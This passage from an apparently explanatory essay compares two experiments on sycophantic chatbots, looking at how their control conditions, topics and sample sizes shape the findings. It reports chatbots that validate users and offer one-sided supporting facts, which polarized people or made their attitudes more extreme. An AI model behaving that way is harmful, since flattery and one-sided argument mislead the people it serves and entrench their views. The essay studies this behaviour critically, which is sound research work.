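| If extra time alone changes polarization by | the baseline's words change it by | and the more sycophantic words by |
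|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.216 | −0.033 |
| −0.100 | −0.116 | +0.067 |
| −0.216 | 0 | +0.183 |

In the bottom row, the baseline's advice does no more than three quiet minutes would, and the more sycophantic chatbot polarizes people who would have calmed down on their own. A reader would draw very different conclusions from the top and bottom rows about whether sycophantic advice is harmful.

The comparison across decisions is weaker evidence. Nobody randomized how long people spent on each decision, and people probably spent longest on the hardest ones, where thinking may be least productive. The chats also varied little in length. Conlon and Schwardmann found other signs that people learned something. On decisions with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, and it made people more certain of their choices. Unaided thinking could do both too, though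 it seems less likely to help someone work out a tax bill.

A timed-reflection condition would distinguish between the rows of the table. Participants would view the decision for three minutes and type reasons for and against each option, without receiving a reply. If this changed polarization by −0.05, the baseline chatbot's replies would account for the remaining −0.166. Participants should also write down which option they are leaning towards, as chatbot users did in their opening message, because stating a preference may make people stick to it.

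An off-topic chat would be a good test of whether contact with a chatbot changes people's choices. It would not be well suited to testing the effect of extra thought, because it would interrupt people's thinking about the decision instead of extending it.

The bonus payments also complicate the comparison with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann promised a bonus to the half of participants whose chats they judged most "engaged and on-topic." Participants who want the bonus have a reason to ask questions and follow up on the answers, so they may learn more than a user who glances at one reply. The no-chat condition offered no bonus for careful thought. Since the bonus applied equally to both chatbots, it shouldn't bias the 0.183 difference between them, but the −0.216 estimate may be larger in magnitude than the effect of an ordinary, half-attentive chat. A timed-reflection condition could offer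 the same bonus for engaged writing.

### Gun control, cats and dogs

The paper that seems to contradict these results is Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. It reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the designs:

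| Experiment | People | Topics | Models | Chatbots compared with a chat about cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,083 | Gun control | GPT-4o | Unprompted, sycophantic, disagreeable |
| Second | 1,019 | Abortion, immigration, universal healthcare | GPT-5 | Unprompted, sycophantic, disagreeable |
| Third | 1,183 | A political issue | GPT-5, Claude, Gemini | Sycophantic and disagreeable, each with or without facts |

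The unprompted chatbot had no special instructions. The sycophantic one had instructions to validate the person's view, and the disagreeable one had instructions to question it and open the person up to other perspectives. Before and after the chat, people rated their attitude and how certain they were of it. An attitude is more extreme the further it is from the middle of the scale.

Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, quotes several of the results, which apparently come from the first experiment:

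- The sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and people 4.04 points more certain.
- The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than the chat about pets did.
- The unprompted chatbot didn't make attitudes significantly more extreme, although Rathje and colleagues had expected it to.

The 2.68 points are probably also relative to the chat about pets. If so, the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbot groups ended up 2.68 + 2.28 = 4.96 points apart. An experiment with only those two groups would have shown a sycophancy effect of about 5 points, although nearly half of it came from the disagreeable chatbot making people more moderate.

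The abstract says that disagreeable chatbots lowered both extremity and certainty, but it doesn't name the comparison. Certainty could have fallen relative to the chat about pets, the sycophantic chatbot or people's own earlier ratings, and each would mean something different. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the same results more cautiously, writing that the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots "sometimes" shifted attitudes. The abstract therefore doesn't show that disagreeable chatbots lowered both measures relative to the control in each of the three experiments.

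The unprompted chatbot could also have made attitudes slightly more or less extreme without the first experiment detecting it. If the experiment's groups were about equal, each had some 270 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations, or a smaller one after adjusting for people's earlier ratings.

In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested which part of sycophancy makes people more extreme. People who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up more extreme than people who used the disagreeable one when the chatbots gave facts, but not when the chatbots only validated or disagreed. The researchers conclude that one-sided facts cause the increase in extremity. Conlon and Schwardmann's results fit this conclusion, since the share of supporting arguments predicted polarization better than agreement did, and flattery predicted it worst.

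But only a comparison with the chat about pets could show whether supportive facts made people more extreme or opposing facts made them less extreme. The conclusion also needs a direct test of whether the difference with facts was larger than the difference without them.

The two papers' findings also seem to conflict on whether people like sycophancy, mostly because their baselines differ. Rathje and colleagues' participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones that challenged their beliefs. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the baseline (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. People may well prefer mild flattery to both criticism and heavy flattery.

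### How much of the disagreement comes from the control?

The papers look less contradictory when their results are side by side.

| Chatbot | Conlon and Schwardmann, compared with no chat | Rathje and colleagues, compared with a chat about pets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Less polarized (−0.216) | No significant rise in extremity |
| Told to be sycophantic | No clear change (−0.033) | More extreme (+2.68 points) |
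| Told to disagree | Not tested | Less extreme (−2.28 points) |

In both columns, the sycophantic chatbot leaves people further apart or more extreme than the ordinary one does. The columns differ in where the zero-effect baseline falls.

Polarization counts the movement of both sides, which affects how the sizes compare. If supporters of gun control average 80 on a 100-point scale and opponents average 20, and each side moves outwards by 2.68 points, the gap between them grows by 5.36 points. Assuming a standard deviation of 30 points, that is an increase of 0.18 standard deviations. The sycophantic chatbot's effect is then about 0.21 standard deviations higher in Rathje and colleagues' experiment than in Conlon and Schwardmann's. If the ordinary chatbot's effect on political attitudes was close to zero, it was also higher in Rathje and colleagues' experiment, by about the same amount.

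A different control could produce exactly this pattern, because changing the control shifts every effect by the same amount. But for that to be the whole explanation, three minutes of talking about cats would have to reduce polarization by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with no chat. That is hard to believe, because people who talk about pets learn nothing about gun control, and in the conspiracy experiments, belief hardly changed after chats about cats and firefighters. Neither paper used both controls on the same topic, so nobody has measured the shift, but it is probably small.

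The difference in topics is a better explanation. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had first seen each decision only minutes before, so even a flattering chatbot could easily mention something they had overlooked. Most Americans, however, have heard the main arguments about gun control many times. If a chatbot's information reduces polarization on unfamiliar problems but not on familiar ones, the effects of both chatbots would again differ between the papers by a similar amount. People who had got a comprehension question wrong, and so had more to learn, also showed a larger reduction in polarization (−0.36 compared with −0.19), although this difference could be chance (p = 0.14).

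Conlon and Schwardmann found that the reduction did not differ significantly between moral decisions and others, or between decisions with a correct answer and those without. This counts against the idea that the reduction is just people finding the right answer. It is weaker evidence about politics, because few people tie their identity to a moral decision like how much of $3 to send to a stranger. One of the thirty decisions, rating support for a policy that would raise incomes but cause inflation, was fairly close to a political attitude. But with about 170 people in each condition, the estimate for a single decision is uncertain by nearly 0.4 standard deviations either way. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could be more harmful on subjects tied to people's identity.

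The outcome measures differ too. People give up money when they send a stranger another dollar, but not when they rate their support for gun control at 95 instead of 90. They may also give a more extreme rating to stay consistent with what they have just told an agreeable chatbot. This could be part of the difference, but researchers would have to compare paid and unpaid versions of the same decision to test it.

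Finally, the instructions may have produced different amounts of sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot still devoted 23% of its considerations to the other side. On the rough line used earlier, a chatbot would begin to polarize people compared with no chat once about 80% of its considerations supported their views, and would increase polarization by 0.24 if all of them did. If Rathje and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot was that one-sided, the instructions alone could explain why it made people more extreme, but not the difference between the ordinary chatbots. Researchers could measure how one-sided the chatbots were by rating both sets of transcripts in the same way.

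### The price of another arm

One experiment could resolve most of this by testing the same chatbots on both kinds of topic, with no chat, timed reflection and a chat about pets as controls. The obstacle is the number of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups at the 5% level, a study needs about

15.7 / d²

people in each group, or arm. Halving the difference makes the study four times as large.

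| Difference to detect | People per arm | Two arms | Three arms | Five arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 780 | 1,180 | 1,960 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 | 4,710 | 7,850 |

More arms also mean more comparisons, which raises the chance of a false positive. To keep the overall risk at about 5%, a researcher who tests all three pairs in a three-arm study can use a threshold of 1.7% for each. That raises the required sample size to about 20.9 / d² people per arm, or about 520 for a difference of 0.2. Naming one main comparison in advance avoids the need for this larger sample.

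Adjusting for a rating taken before the chat can reduce the required sample by more than this. If ratings before and after the chat have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment reduces the number of people needed by 64%, from 390 per arm to about 140. Political attitudes are often at least that stable over a few minutes, which helps experiments like Rathje and colleagues'.

Studying polarization takes more people than an ordinary comparison because it involves four averages instead of two, one for each leaning in each condition. It takes about three times as many, even after accounting for the variation that people's leanings explain. With one decision per person, detecting the 0.183 difference between the chatbots would take roughly 1,400 people per arm.

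Conlon and Schwardmann needed only 1,510 people because they used a within-person design, in which each participant goes through every condition. Each person made ten decisions, which gave about 15,100 choices, or 5,000 per condition. If every choice had come from a different person, the standard error of the −0.216 estimate would have been about 0.034, and the published one is 0.035. Ten decisions by one person therefore gave nearly as much precision as single decisions by ten people, presumably because how someone splits a budget barely predicts how they will estimate a tax bill. The design reduces recruitment more than total participant time, because the typical participant spent an hour on the study.

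When the outcome is the same each time, a within-person design also needs fewer people. Someone who tends to give high ratings does so in both conditions, so subtracting one rating from the other removes that tendency. The total number of people needed for two conditions is about 15.7 × (1 − r) / d², where r is the correlation between a person's two outcomes and d is the difference between conditions in standard deviations. For a difference of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5, a within-person design needs about 200 people, compared with 780 for a between-person design.

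The danger is carry-over, when one condition affects what people do in the next. A participant who has just used a flattering chatbot may find the baseline chatbot cold and so pay more attention to its objections. Someone who has learned from a chatbot to look for the other side of an argument may keep doing so in the no-chat condition, which would make choices there less polarized and hide part of the chatbot's effect. The quiz takers who gradually learned to distrust Claude show that such changes can happen within ten questions. Participants who go through several conditions can also more easily guess what the researchers are comparing.

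Conlon and Schwardmann checked for carry-over by comparing early and late decisions. The baseline chatbot's effect was −0.179 in the first five decisions and −0.236 in the last five, not a significant difference (p = 0.36). They conclude that contrast with the more sycophantic chatbot doesn't explain the result. This is evidence against large distortions, but the interval implied by that p-value includes a change of up to about 0.18, nearly as big as the effect itself. The early decisions could also already reflect carry-over, since more than half of the participants would have met the more sycophantic chatbot before their third decision.

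The first decision is the only one that carry-over can't affect. Analyzing only that decision makes the study an ordinary comparison of three groups of about 500 people. The estimated effect would be uncertain by about 0.2 standard deviations either way, which is barely precise enough to confirm a reduction of 0.216 and not precise enough to detect the difference between the chatbots. Researchers who expect carry-over can recruit more people for fewer decisions each, or leave a day between conditions and accept that some participants won't return.

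Some outcomes don't suit a within-person design. A person who has discussed gun control with a flattering AI can't go back and form the opinion they would have had without it. Researchers could use a different issue for each condition and assign the pairings at random. One participant might discuss guns with the flattering AI, discuss immigration with the ordinary one, and answer a question about healthcare without chatting first. That would work if opinions on the three issues were fairly separate, but in American politics they often aren't. It wouldn't work for Omar's loneliness, which can't be divided by topic.
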